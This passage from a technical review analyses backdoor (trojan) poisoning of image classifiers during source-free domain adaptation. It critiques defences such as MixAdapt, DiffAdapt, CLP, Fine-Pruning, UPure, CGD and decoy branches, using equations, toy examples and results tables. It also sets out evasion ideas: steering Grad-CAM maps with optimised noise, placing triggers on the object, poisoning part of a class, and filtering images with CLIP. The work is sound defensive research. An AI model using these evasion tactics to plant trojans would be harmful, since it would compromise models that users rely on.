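MixAdapt relies on the source model to separate object from background, but the source model may itself contain a trojan. Sheng and colleagues designed *AdaptGuard* to counter this threat. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared Grad-CAM maps from a clean and a trojaned traffic-sign classifier. Adding a small square trigger barely changed the clean model's maps, but in the trojaned model, the map for the attacker's class highlighted the trigger. MixAdapt would treat that region as part of the object and leave it almost unchanged.

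PatchSearch, a defence by Tejankar and colleagues, uses the same behaviour to find the trigger. It trains a network on the suspect data and then searches where the network's Grad-CAM map is highest. MixAdapt, by contrast, works only if the trigger lies where the map is low, so it has to take its maps from a model that hasn't yet learned the trigger.

Unfortunately, that is also the model that copes worst with the new domain. Several papers show how its maps can go astray:

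- In *Continual-MAE* (2023), the source model's maps scatter and miss the foreground on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures.
- In *DeepMerge II* (2021), a network trained on simulated galaxies without noise focuses on the noise when the target images contain it.
- In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a chest X-ray model confidently misses collapsed lungs in data from another source, and its maps fall on the image edges instead of the lungs.

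Grad-CAM isn't fully reliable in a familiar domain either. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) shows it failing on a network that cannot use part of the image.

A bad map should harm accuracy, since MixAdapt then blends other pictures into the object. A bad map's effect on security depends on the trigger. If the trigger covers the whole image, some of it will spread wherever the map is low. The Office-Home results fit this. The source models were least accurate on clip art, yet MixAdapt with SHOT cut the perturbation's success rate there from 59.2% to 2.7% for models trained on product pictures and from 41.7% to 0.5% for models trained on real-world photographs. Clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points in the first case and rose slightly in the second.

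### If the trigger draws the map's attention

A more worrying possibility is that the clean source model assigns high importance to the trigger itself, since Sheng and colleagues chose triggers that pretrained networks respond to. No experiment isolates the effect of this on MixAdapt, so the concern is based on reasoning.

If the map for "mug" covers the trigger instead of the mug, the mask is close to 0 on the trigger. The poisoned image then keeps nearly all of the trigger, and almost none of it is blended into other images. The mug counts as background, so MixAdapt blends other pictures into it. The model therefore trains on images with a clear trigger and a partly obscured mug, much like the moderately perturbed images that strengthened Connor and Emanuele's attack.

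The faint 2024 perturbation doesn't seem to have caused this, judging by the drop to 3.6% on Office-Home. It was spread over the whole image, so the map had no single region to focus on. The stronger 2025 perturbation is confined to a square and would be a much more likely cause, but Sheng and colleagues were no longer working on MixAdapt by then.

MixAdapt uses the map for the *predicted* class, so one result from Selvaraju and colleagues may be less reassuring than it seems. They altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" still found the animals. In this example, MixAdapt would use the map for "airliner".

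An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to cause this failure. *Februus* (2019) shows that optimised noise can move a Grad-CAM map to a chosen region. A simpler option is to put the trigger on the object in every poisoned picture. Other mixing defences have done much worse against attackers who planned for them. Borgnia and colleagues found that averaging four images at a time held one targeted poisoning attack to 5% success, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker prepared the poison on networks trained with the same mixing.

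## Can a user find and down-weight the poisoned images?

In the 2025 version of their study, Sheng and colleagues replaced MixAdapt with DiffAdapt, which leaves the images unchanged and adjusts how much each one counts in training. The aim is to give the poisoned images so little weight that the model barely learns from them.

A year earlier, in the 2024 version, they had described detecting triggered images and giving them low weights as the direct approach, but rejected it because they considered accurate detection impractical when the target images have no labels and come from an unfamiliar domain. DiffAdapt partly addresses this objection by testing the images on a model that has already adapted to the target domain and by judging whole classes instead of single images.

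### From noise to loss weights

DiffAdapt has four steps:

1. Run SHOT or NRC on the target images as usual, accepting that the resulting model may contain a trojan.
2. Give this model each image twice, once unchanged and once with random noise added, and measure how far the prediction moves.
3. Average the movement over all images with the same pseudo-label.
4. Adapt again, multiplying each image's loss by the average for its class.

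The risky first run is necessary because the clean source model hasn't learned the trigger, so its predictions for poisoned mugs would look mostly normal. The final run should start from the source model again, because starting from the adapted model would carry over any trojan that formed in the first run.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to three equations:

$$d_i = D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i+\epsilon_i)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = k} d_i, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\hat y_i}\,\ell_i$$

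Here $f$ is the model from the first run, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise, and $D$ is a distance between two predictions. The weight $w_k$ is the average movement of the $n_k$ images with pseudo-label $k$, and $\ell_i$ is the SHOT or NRC loss on image $i$.

Suppose there are three mugs, three staplers and three lamps, and the attacker has put the trigger on all the mugs. Let $D$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If the model's prediction for a stapler is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) without noise and (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) with it, the movement is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. Invented values for all nine images might look like this:

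| Pseudo-class | Movement of the three predictions | Weight of the class | Share of the total loss if all $\ell_i$ are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (all with the trigger) | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Stapler | 0.40, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Lamp | 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30 | 40% |

Without the weights, each class would contribute a third of the loss. The last lamp's prediction moves almost as little as those of the mugs, so it would look suspicious if judged alone, but averaging gives it the same weight as the other lamps.

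In this example a mug has an eighth of a stapler's weight. In the toy classifier from earlier, if the content weight stays at 1, this makes the trigger weight take 39 updates to pass 0.5 instead of five, so the trojan still forms, but more slowly. Down-weighting helps more if the content weight can also grow, because the staplers still train it at full strength. The trigger weight then peaks at about an eighth of the content weight, compared with about two fifths when all images count equally.

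A poisoned image can also influence training through the losses of other images. In NRC, a clean image may have a poisoned neighbour, and the model then learns to make similar predictions for both. In SHOT, poisoned images affect the class centroids and the average prediction. Putting a low weight on a poisoned image's own loss doesn't prevent these effects unless the user also applies the weights to the neighbours, the centroids and the average prediction.

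The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* traces the down-weighting of suspicious images to research on wrong labels. In one such method, Co-teaching, two networks train together and each picks the images with the smallest loss for the other to train on, since images with wrong labels tend to have a large loss. That rule would work badly here because an image of a mug that contains the trigger and has the pseudo-label "mug" fits its label very well, so its loss is small.

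DiffAdapt does nearly the opposite and gives the most weight to classes whose predictions are unsteady. When a prediction changes a lot under noise, the model was often unsure of it, and the pseudo-label is more likely to be wrong. So even when no images are poisoned, DiffAdapt may give the most weight to the classes with the least reliable pseudo-labels.

### Does a poisoned image resist noise?

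DiffAdapt assumes that a poisoned image has two features pointing to its class, while a clean image has one. A poisoned image of a mug shows the mug and also carries a trigger that the model has linked to mugs. If noise obscures part of the mug, the trigger still supports the same prediction, so the prediction should change less than it would for a clean image.

In the toy classifier, this follows from the shape of the probability curve, which flattens as the score grows. Suppose the first run has raised the trigger weight to 1, and the noise moves every score 0.5 towards zero:

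| Image | Confidence without noise | Confidence with noise | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mug with trigger | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Doubtful mug with trigger | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Clear stapler | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Doubtful stapler | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The doubtful mug moves more than the clear stapler, so no cut-off would separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The class averages, 0.06 for the mugs and 0.09 for the staplers, are still in the right order, but partly because the two classes are equally easy in this example. If all the staplers were clear and all the mugs doubtful, the poisoned class would get the higher weight.

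Experiments in supervised learning support the premise. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by Gao and colleagues that a trojaned model's prediction for a triggered image stays the same when the image is mixed with various clean ones. In *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), Pu, Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a patch of adversarial noise at a random position. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, either with a BadNets patch or Hello Kitty blended in at 20%. Most of the poisoned images kept nearly the same prediction, but so did some clean ones.

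Because of this overlap, Pu and colleagues start with the images whose predictions move most, which are probably clean, rather than treat a steady prediction as proof of poisoning. They make the model unlearn those images, train it on the rest and repeat, until it has a strong trojan and has forgotten much of the ordinary task. They then count an image as clean if this model's prediction differs from its supplied label. The method works well in their tests, with an average attack success rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, but it needs labels, which a user adapting a model to unlabelled data does not have.

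They also offer a theorem to explain the robustness of poisoned images. It treats the network as kernel regression, which is much simpler, and its conclusion applies as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. An attacker who poisons one class of Office-Home controls only about 1.5% of the images, so the theorem offers little assurance for DiffAdapt.

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, found the opposite pattern. They rotated each training image, applied an affine change, which can shift, scale or skew it, and measured how far its features moved. In a trojaned network, the features of poisoned images moved more than those of clean ones. Their method labels the 5% of images whose features moved most as poisoned and the 20% whose features moved least as clean. In most tests, almost all the labels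 in both groups were correct. The attacks included a blended Hello Kitty trigger and two clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images belonged to the attacker's class, as they mostly do in model adaptation.

Their explanation is that a network overfits to the trigger, which varies much less from image to image than the objects do. Rotating an image breaks the match with the memorised trigger, so its features move back towards those of its real class.

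Both findings can be true, because the tests use different perturbations and different measurements. Rotation changes the trigger's position and orientation, but noise does not. If a poisoned image of a mug loses its trigger, its features may change a lot while the prediction stays "mug", because the mug is still in the picture. DiffAdapt uses noise and measures predictions, and both choices favour its premise.

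Noise can still damage a trigger. If it also halves the trigger feature in the toy classifier, the two mugs move by 0.07 and 0.20. Their average of 0.13 exceeds the staplers' 0.09, so DiffAdapt would give the poisoned class the higher weight. The premise therefore has to hold for the particular trigger and noise, and the user knows the noise but not the trigger.

Neither rule has been reliable in every test. Chen, Wu and Wang reported that their method for removing trojans brought attack success below 1% for every attack they tried on CIFAR-10. When Pu and colleagues ran it on the same dataset with half as many poisoned images, the BadNets patch succeeded 1.2% of the time, but the blended trigger succeeded 98.5%.

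### CLP and Fine-Pruning

Sheng and colleagues compared DiffAdapt with two older defences that remove parts of a trained network. The trojan forms during adaptation, so a user would have to apply either defence to the adapted model.

Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A channel that detects a small trigger should have a high constant, because a small change in the image makes a large difference to its output. The exact constant is hard to compute, but the network's weights give an upper bound:

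$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{Lip} \le \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

$F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to channel $k$ in layer $l$, $w_k^{(l)}$ holds that channel's weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of an earlier layer. The product of these spectral norms is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP only has to compare the norms of the channels' own weights. It removes any channel whose norm is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. If the norms in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $u = 3$ removes every channel with a norm above 1.6.

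To check that this finds the right channels, Zheng and colleagues trained a network with a BadNets trojan and compared each channel's output with and without the trigger. The channels that changed most tended to have unusually high bounds. CLP needs no images, so it suits a user who can't trust theirs, and it took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. SSDA's compression step follows the same principle but uses a cutoff of one standard deviation, and it damaged the network far more.

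Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found in *Fine-Pruning* that a trojan tends to use neurons that clean images leave idle. Their defence records each neuron's average output on clean images, removes the least active neurons from the last convolutional layer until accuracy starts to drop, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. It uses both steps because pruning alone can miss a trojan that shares neurons with the ordinary task, and training alone leaves the idle neurons unchanged, since clean images don't activate them.

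In a trojaned speech-recognition network, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without a defence, 43.5% after further training, and 2% after Fine-Pruning, which combines pruning with further training. Fine-Pruning was less effective on traffic signs, where the attacker wanted any wrong answer and the success rate fell from 99% to 29%.

Other researchers have had mixed results with both defences. The table gives averages on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, a ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks and Pu and colleagues tested five.

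| Defence | Tested by | Attack success, before → after (%) | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Zheng and colleagues | 98.7 → 2.8 | 94.0 → 93.4 |
| CLP | Pu and colleagues | 88.4 → 30.8 | 87.1 → 32.6 |
| Fine-Pruning | Zheng and colleagues | 98.7 → 39.3 | 94.0 → 90.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | Pu and colleagues | 88.4 → 78.7 | 87.1 → 79.0 |

Both groups used $u = 3$ for CLP, so the threshold doesn't explain why accuracy fell by more than 50 points in one set of experiments and barely changed in the other. The choice of attacks contributes to the difference in attack success, but such a large loss of accuracy suggests that the implementations or the trained networks differed in some important way. A baseline that varies this much is a poor basis for comparison unless the experimenters have tuned it carefully.

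Both baselines are also at a disadvantage in model adaptation, because the triggers are patterns that the source model's existing filters already respond to, and adaptation changes the weights relatively little. The trojan may therefore work without any channel that has an extreme norm or any neuron that is idle on clean images. CLP's margin for error was smallest for a clean-label attack, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this trojan raised the norms less.

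Fine-Pruning also needs clean data, and Sheng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this made such defences impractical in model adaptation. A user could instead measure the neurons' activity on the suspect images. A neuron that responds only to the trigger would still look nearly idle, because so few images contain the trigger. But Fine-Pruning's training step would then use the poisoned images too, and could rebuild the trojan.

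It is also unclear what the Fine-Pruning baseline did. Sheng and colleagues describe it as removing neurons with high activation, whereas Liu and colleagues remove the least active ones first. This may be just a slip in the description. But if the experiments followed that description, they removed the neurons the model uses most and didn't test Fine-Pruning as Liu and colleagues designed it.

### Strong against one trigger, weak against the other

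DiffAdapt's results depend mainly on the trigger. These are average attack success rates in the 2025 version, with SHOT as the adaptation method:

| Trigger and dataset | No defence (%) | DiffAdapt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Office | 81.6 | 15.4 |
| Perturbation, Office-Home | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Blended, Office-Home | 80.8 | 69.6 |

After DiffAdapt, the perturbation hardly works on Office-Home, and its success rate on Office falls by about four fifths. The blended trigger still works more than two thirds of the time on Office-Home. Fine-Pruning does better there, at 63.3%, but both rates are still high. On a larger network, ResNet-101, DiffAdapt cuts the blended trigger's success rate from 87.9% to 37.9%, so the weak result on Office-Home doesn't apply to every network.

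One possible reason for the difference is that the noise test doesn't single out the class with the blended trigger. The 2025 perturbation is a high-contrast square that the attacker computes to resemble the attacker's class. Weak noise is unlikely to hide it, so predictions for images containing it should be very steady. The Hello Kitty picture is mixed into the whole image, and noise may disturb its outlines more easily. But Pu and colleagues found that predictions for images with a blended Hello Kitty were steady too, at least in networks trained from scratch with a very strong trojan.

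DiffAdapt may also correctly give the poisoned class a low weight, with the model learning the trigger anyway. In the toy classifier, a low weight slows the trojan's growth but never stops it. Comparing the class weights for the two triggers would show which explanation is right. If the poisoned class had a low weight with both triggers, the noise test would be working but the weighting would be too weak. A weight near the average for the blended trigger would mean that the noise test had failed.

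Sheng and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that DiffAdapt "always" does better than the baselines. Across 12 comparisons (three datasets, two triggers and two adaptation methods), DiffAdapt has the lowest attack success rate in ten, but CLP keeps more clean accuracy than DiffAdapt in six. DiffAdapt is best on both measures in only four.

The ten lower success rates are the more important result, since a defence that preserves accuracy by leaving the trojan in place isn't much use. But DiffAdapt isn't always the better choice for a user who cares about accuracy on ordinary images, because the amount of accuracy lost for the extra security varies with the dataset and trigger.

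With DiffAdapt, the perturbation attack's success rate fell to 2.6% on Office-Home. Like MixAdapt's results, this suggests that much of the attack's success came from poisoning, unless DiffAdapt made the model less likely to predict the attacker's class for any image.

### Damage that overall accuracy can hide

DiffAdapt gives every image in a pseudo-class the same weight, so down-weighting poisoned mug images also removes most of the influence of any clean ones in that pseudo-class. The model then improves less on mugs than on other classes, and may do little better on them than the unadapted source model.

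Overall accuracy would barely show this, because a single class makes up only about 1.5% to 3.2% of the test images, depending on the dataset. An extreme defence that stopped the model from ever answering "mug" would reduce the attack success rate to zero. On Office-Home, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, or slightly less because the model already got some of the mugs wrong. The defence would look excellent by the two standard measures, even though the model could no longer recognise a mug.

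DiffAdapt is much milder than this extreme case. The weights are small but not zero, the source model can already recognise many mugs, and SHOT's diversity term pushes the model to use every class. But the extreme case shows that a reader can't tell from the two numbers whether a model ignores the trigger or rarely predicts the attacker's class. Sheng and colleagues always attack class 0, so reporting the accuracy for class 0 alone would be enough to tell. Each Office-Home domain has only about 12 test images of a typical class, but pooling the 12 tasks would give a usable estimate.

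The main tables also lack results for DiffAdapt on unpoisoned data. A user who doesn't know whether an attacker has poisoned the images has to run the defence every time, and in most cases there may be nothing to find. Even on clean images, DiffAdapt will give some classes less weight than others, because predictions for distinctive objects are steadier under noise than those for objects that look alike. Bicycles could easily get a lower weight than folders, for example. This might be harmless, since an easy class needs less training, but a user should know how much harm a false alarm does before adopting the method.

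Nor do the tables show what happens when the attacker poisons only part of a class. Averaging works best when every image in the class carries the trigger, and becomes less effective as the poisoned share falls. Suppose the predictions for poisoned images move by 0.05 and those for clean images of the same class by 0.40:

| Share of the class that is poisoned | Weight of the class |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 |
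| 50% | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 0% | 0.40 |

When a fifth of the class is poisoned, the triggered images keep more than four fifths of the weight they would have had in an unpoisoned class. Poisoning fewer images may do less damage. In Borgnia and colleagues' supervised experiments, poisoning a tenth of a class worked less than half as often as poisoning all of it. But Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack on semi-supervised learning worked on CIFAR-10 with only about 2% of a class poisoned. If a similar attack works in model adaptation, it would hardly change DiffAdapt's class averages.

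Poisoning can be partial even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the defence. A supplier may control only some of the mug pictures. An attacker who chooses images using a model's predictions will miss some mugs and put the trigger on a few other objects, whose pseudo-labels may differ. The first run can help with these objects, because the trojan it creates may cause the model to label them as mugs, and the averaging then includes them.

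Weighting each image by its own movement would handle partial poisoning better and would spare the clean mugs. It would also bring back the problem that led Sheng and colleagues to doubt detection in 2024, which is that many clean images have steady predictions. A compromise would combine an image's own movement with its class average, but Sheng and colleagues don't compare the two forms of weighting with each other in their main comparisons.

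### Running the method, and comparing it with MixAdapt

Sheng and colleagues present DiffAdapt as an addition to any existing adaptation method. It requires a second full adaptation, which roughly doubles the training time, and a pass through the data to measure the effect of noise. This extra computation is tolerable for datasets of a few thousand images. MixAdapt needs less computation because it computes its masks once and adapts the model once.

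The DiffAdapt paper describes its noise as Gaussian, but the experiments used uniform noise, so anyone trying to reproduce the method will have to choose between them. Uniform noise between $-a$ and $a$ has a standard deviation of about $0.58a$, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $a$ would be about 1.7 times as strong. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so it includes occasional large values. The choice might not change the order of the classes much, but the strength of the noise determines how far every prediction moves, and therefore every weight.

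The paper's conclusion has a more obvious error. It still describes MixAdapt's exchange of backgrounds, which is no longer part of the method. This doesn't affect the experiments, but someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion would read about two different defences.

It is tempting to set the results of the two side by side. These are the averages for SHOT on Office-Home:

| Trigger | MixAdapt, 2024 attack (%) | DiffAdapt, 2025 attack (%) |
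|---|---|---|
| Blended | 29.7 → 9.9 | 80.8 → 69.6 |
| Perturbation | 23.4 → 3.6 | 75.8 → 2.6 |

MixAdapt and DiffAdapt faced different attacks, as the undefended rates show, so their figures aren't comparable, even though MixAdapt seems far better against the blended trigger and DiffAdapt seems slightly better against the perturbation.

Comparing the percentage reductions doesn't solve the problem, because a stronger trigger could make MixAdapt less effective and DiffAdapt more effective. MixAdapt leaves most of the trigger on the poisoned image, which may be enough for a strong trigger to work, and a high-contrast square could distort its Grad-CAM maps. DiffAdapt works only if the model relies on the trigger enough to make the model's predictions unusually steady. The 2024 perturbation succeeded less than a quarter of the time, so its poisoned images might not have stood out, and DiffAdapt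 might have done very little against it.

Running MixAdapt against the 2025 attacks would have been a straightforward test, since both versions use the same datasets, adaptation methods and main network. It would also have shown whether the two defences work better together. They act on different parts of the process, so a user could both swap the images' backgrounds and weight their losses. However, mixing would put traces of the trigger on images of other classes, so doing it before the noise test might make the poisoned class harder to find.

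## Would other trojan defences work without labels or clean data?

Sheng and colleagues compared DiffAdapt with only two other defences, CLP and Fine-Pruning, partly because most of the rest need labelled samples. Labels are one of several things that a defence may require:

| Requirement | Does a user adapting on untrusted images have it? |
|---|---|
| Labels for the suspect images | No, only pseudo-labels from a model that may be learning the trojan |
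| A small clean sample | Only if they collect it themselves |
| A second, trustworthy model | Often, since CLIP is public, but it may be poor on specialised images |
| Control over training | Yes |
| Triggered inputs to the finished model | Only once the attack has started |

Pseudo-labels can sometimes replace labels, so a "no" in the table doesn't rule a defence out. But many defences look for images whose labels contradict their content, and in model adaptation most poisoned images have the right pseudo-label.

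### Adding noise to fine detail

Semi-supervised learning offers the closest precedent, because the attacker there also poisons only unlabelled images. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, designed a defence against the repeating grid trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues. Their method, UPure, alters every unlabelled image before training:

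1. It rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, using a discrete cosine transform. Some of the patterns are broad changes in brightness and others are fine detail.
2. It adds random noise to the finest patterns. In a 32×32 image, these are a quarter of the total.
3. It converts the result back into an image.

The trigger is a grid of thin lines, which contains a lot of fine detail, whereas objects are recognisable mostly by their broad shapes. Adding noise to the fine detail should therefore spoil the trigger and leave the object recognisable. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, UPure cut the attack success rate from 97.5% to zero, while accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. With ReMixMatch, a related method, the attack still succeeded 29.6% of the time.

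It isn't obvious why UPure works so well. Lee and colleagues' image-quality figures imply that the noise typically changes a pixel by about 1.4 brightness levels, while the trigger's lines have a strength of 30. A user facing a different trigger would want to know how such weak noise has such a large effect.

UPure is easy to transfer to model adaptation, since it needs only the images. But it adds noise to the fine detail, and the Hello Kitty picture consists mainly of broad shapes, which that noise would leave intact. Lee and colleagues avoided adding noise to the broad patterns because it would damage the objects as well. The computed perturbation may contain more fine detail, but its 2025 version is so strong that gentle noise seems unlikely to hide it.

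### Separating the data with CLIP

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP to check the label of every training image. Their method, CGD, gives each image two scores:

$$S_i^{CLIP} = -\log p_{CLIP}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad S_i^{model} = -\log p_{model}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the supplied label of image $x_i$, and $p_{model}$ comes from the user's own network after five passes through the suspect data. A high CLIP score means the label doesn't fit the picture, as when a BadNets attacker labels a stapler "mug". A low model score means the network has learned the image unusually quickly. This can expose clean-label attacks, where the label is right but the trigger makes it very easy to predict.

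CGD treats an image as poisoned if its CLIP score is in the highest 10% or its model score is in the lowest 10%. It treats an image as clean if its CLIP score is outside the highest 20% and its model score is outside the lowest 20%, and leaves the rest unused. It then continues training the network as usual on the clean images, and uses the suspect ones to push the network away from the supplied labels and towards CLIP's predictions.

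Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, CGD lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The separation and retraining took less than three minutes. Xu and colleagues also ran three attacks on each of 17 datasets, and CGD failed completely only once, when one attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, still succeeded every time. CLIP's accuracy on SVHN was 13.4%. A trojan in CLIP itself did little harm when they tested it with a BadNets trigger.

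### What CLIP would reveal during adaptation

A user without labels could run CGD on pseudo-labels from the adapted model. Xu and colleagues tested it only with supplied labels, so what would happen is a matter of inference. Some invented probabilities show the problem:

| Image | Label to check | CLIP's probability for that label | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets attack: triggered stapler | Mug (changed by the attacker) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
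| Adaptation: triggered mug | Mug (pseudo-label) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Adaptation: clean stapler | Stapler (pseudo-label) | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Adaptation: another clean stapler | Lamp (wrong pseudo-label) | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The triggered mug really is a mug, so CLIP's prediction matches its pseudo-label and the image gets a low score. The high scores go to clean images that the adapted model has mislabelled. On Office-Home, where SHOT's accuracy is about 70%, there would be about three times as many of these as fit in the top 10%.

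An attacker who chooses images with CLIP weakens the signal further, since CLIP already assigns most of those images to the attacker's class. Some signal might remain, because the attacker chooses the images before adding the trigger and the user runs CLIP on them afterwards. A strong Hello Kitty blend could lower CLIP's confidence in the mug. But the attacker can also run CLIP after adding the trigger, and leave out any picture that it no longer classifies as a mug. The extra images near the boundary of the class would be easier to notice, because CLIP's top prediction for them is a different class.

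That leaves the model score, which CGD uses against clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of three such attacks from at least 93.9% to at most 0.1%. But those networks were trained from scratch. After five passes they were still learning to recognise ordinary objects, so images with an easy trigger stood out by their low scores. A source model is already confident about many target images when adaptation begins, and SHOT trains it to be confident about all of them, so many clean images would have low scores too.

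Poisoned images would also make up a smaller share of the images CGD flags in Office-Home than in CIFAR-10. The clean-label attacks poisoned half of one CIFAR-10 class, or 5% of the data, so poisoned images could make up half of the 10% that CGD flags for low model scores. One poisoned class of Office-Home is about 1.5% of the data. Even if the poisoned images had the lowest scores, at least 85% of the flagged images would be clean, and CGD would push the model away from their mostly correct labels. A stricter threshold would help, but the user doesn't know how many images the attacker has poisoned.

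### A decoy branch that absorbs the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the trojan form in an added shallow branch, the decoy, which the user later throws away. The decoy runs beside the main network from the input to the classifier. A trigger is usually simpler than an object, so the decoy tends to learn the trigger first.

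During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches. The weight of the main branch is

$$w_{main} = \frac{E_{main}}{E_{main}+E_{decoy}}$$

where $E$ is the entropy of a branch's prediction for the image. If the decoy is confident, with an entropy of 0.1, and the main branch is unsure, with an entropy of 0.9, the main branch gets a weight of 0.9. This gives it a chance to learn clean images that the decoy happened to learn early.

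The weighting alone would give the main branch the same chance as the decoy to learn the trigger. Zhu and colleagues therefore add losses that push the two branches towards different features and predictions, and that keep the decoy learning in the direction it took at the start. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 90.8% without these losses and 0.5% with all of them.

The method needs no clean samples and also works on pretrained networks. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet data with 10% of the images poisoned, the decoy reduced the attack success rate from 97.3% to 0.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged. This result is encouraging for model adaptation, which also starts from a trained model.

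But this was a BadNets attack with changed labels. A pretrained network shown a triggered stapler labelled "mug" makes a large error, which the decoy can reduce by learning the trigger. During adaptation, the source model already predicts "mug" for most triggered mugs, so the decoy has much less error to reduce. The losses that separate the branches could also harm adaptation, because they change the predictions of the model that produces the pseudo-labels. The published experiments don't show whether the decoy would still learn the trigger first.

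The decoy's size can matter a great deal. Against WaNet, the image-warping trigger, a decoy with two blocks of layers held the attack's success rate to 1.3%, while decoys with one or three blocks left it above 80%. All the sizes worked against BadNets patches and blended pictures, which are more like the triggers Sheng and colleagues used. A user who met a more complicated trigger could not tell that the decoy was the wrong size.

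### Repairing the model after deployment

*Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) describes a defence that needs neither labels nor clean data. It takes a trojaned model and about 100 of the images the model receives in use, some of which contain the trigger. Liang is also an author of SHOT and of the DiffAdapt paper, which cites this defence but doesn't compare against it.

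The method finds triggered images by testing one image at a time. It removes neurons that respond strongly to that image but matter little for the batch as a whole, then counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image contains the trigger, the removed neurons probably include some that the trojan depends on, so the model stops giving other triggered images the false label and the count is high.

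The next step estimates how much each neuron contributes to the trojan, using the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory. Neurons often work together, so removing one at a time can give a misleading picture. The Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over different orders of adding or removing neurons:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons present when neuron $i$ joins, and $V$ is the attack success rate. Suppose the trojan involves two neurons, A and B. The attack success rate is 0% with neither, 80% with only A, 10% with only B and 90% with both. A adds 80 points whether it joins before or after B, so its value is 80. B adds 10 points either way, so its value is 10. The method removes neurons that contribute a lot to the attack and little to ordinary accuracy. It uses the model's own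 predictions as labels.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, this lowered the average attack success rate from 88.2% to 2.3% and accuracy from 92.3% to 89.7%. When triggered images made up only 1% of the inputs, pooling 20 batches was enough.

Running the method on the adaptation images before deployment probably wouldn't work, because it needs triggered images of classes other than the trojan's target, and the user gets those only when someone uses the trojan. Removing the trojan's neurons changes the prediction for a triggered stapler from "mug" back to "stapler", but the prediction for a triggered mug shouldn't change. Given triggered mugs, the Shapley step could remove neurons that recognise mugs, since these also support the answer "mug" and contribute little to accuracy over 65 classes. After deployment, the method might limit the damage from a long attack, but the first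 attempts would succeed.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for an image and for a slightly altered copy designed to fool it, which might also make the network ignore triggers. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* that this training does little for domain adaptation even against the adversarial examples it is meant for, and that it lowers accuracy on clean images.

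They trace the failure to the missing labels. Let $e_{clean}$ and $e_{adv}$ be the model's error rates on clean and altered target images, and $d$ the share of images for which the two predictions differ. Then

$$e_{adv} \le d + e_{clean}$$

Adversarial training reduces $d$. When labels are available, it keeps the clean prediction close to the correct class while moving the perturbed prediction towards it. Without labels, the two predictions can agree on a wrong class, so $d$ can fall while $e_{clean}$ rises. Huang and colleagues avoid this by adapting a model, freezing it, and training a second network to match its predictions. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds target images to the training set gradually, starting with those whose pseudo-labels are most confident, and reports average gains of 15.8% in robustness.

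Both results concern adversarial examples, not trojans. If the frozen model already had a trojan, the second network would train on the same triggered mugs with the same answer, "mug", and could acquire the trojan too. The 2025 perturbation also changes pixels by far more than the small amounts that adversarial training normally covers.

### Attackers who know the defence

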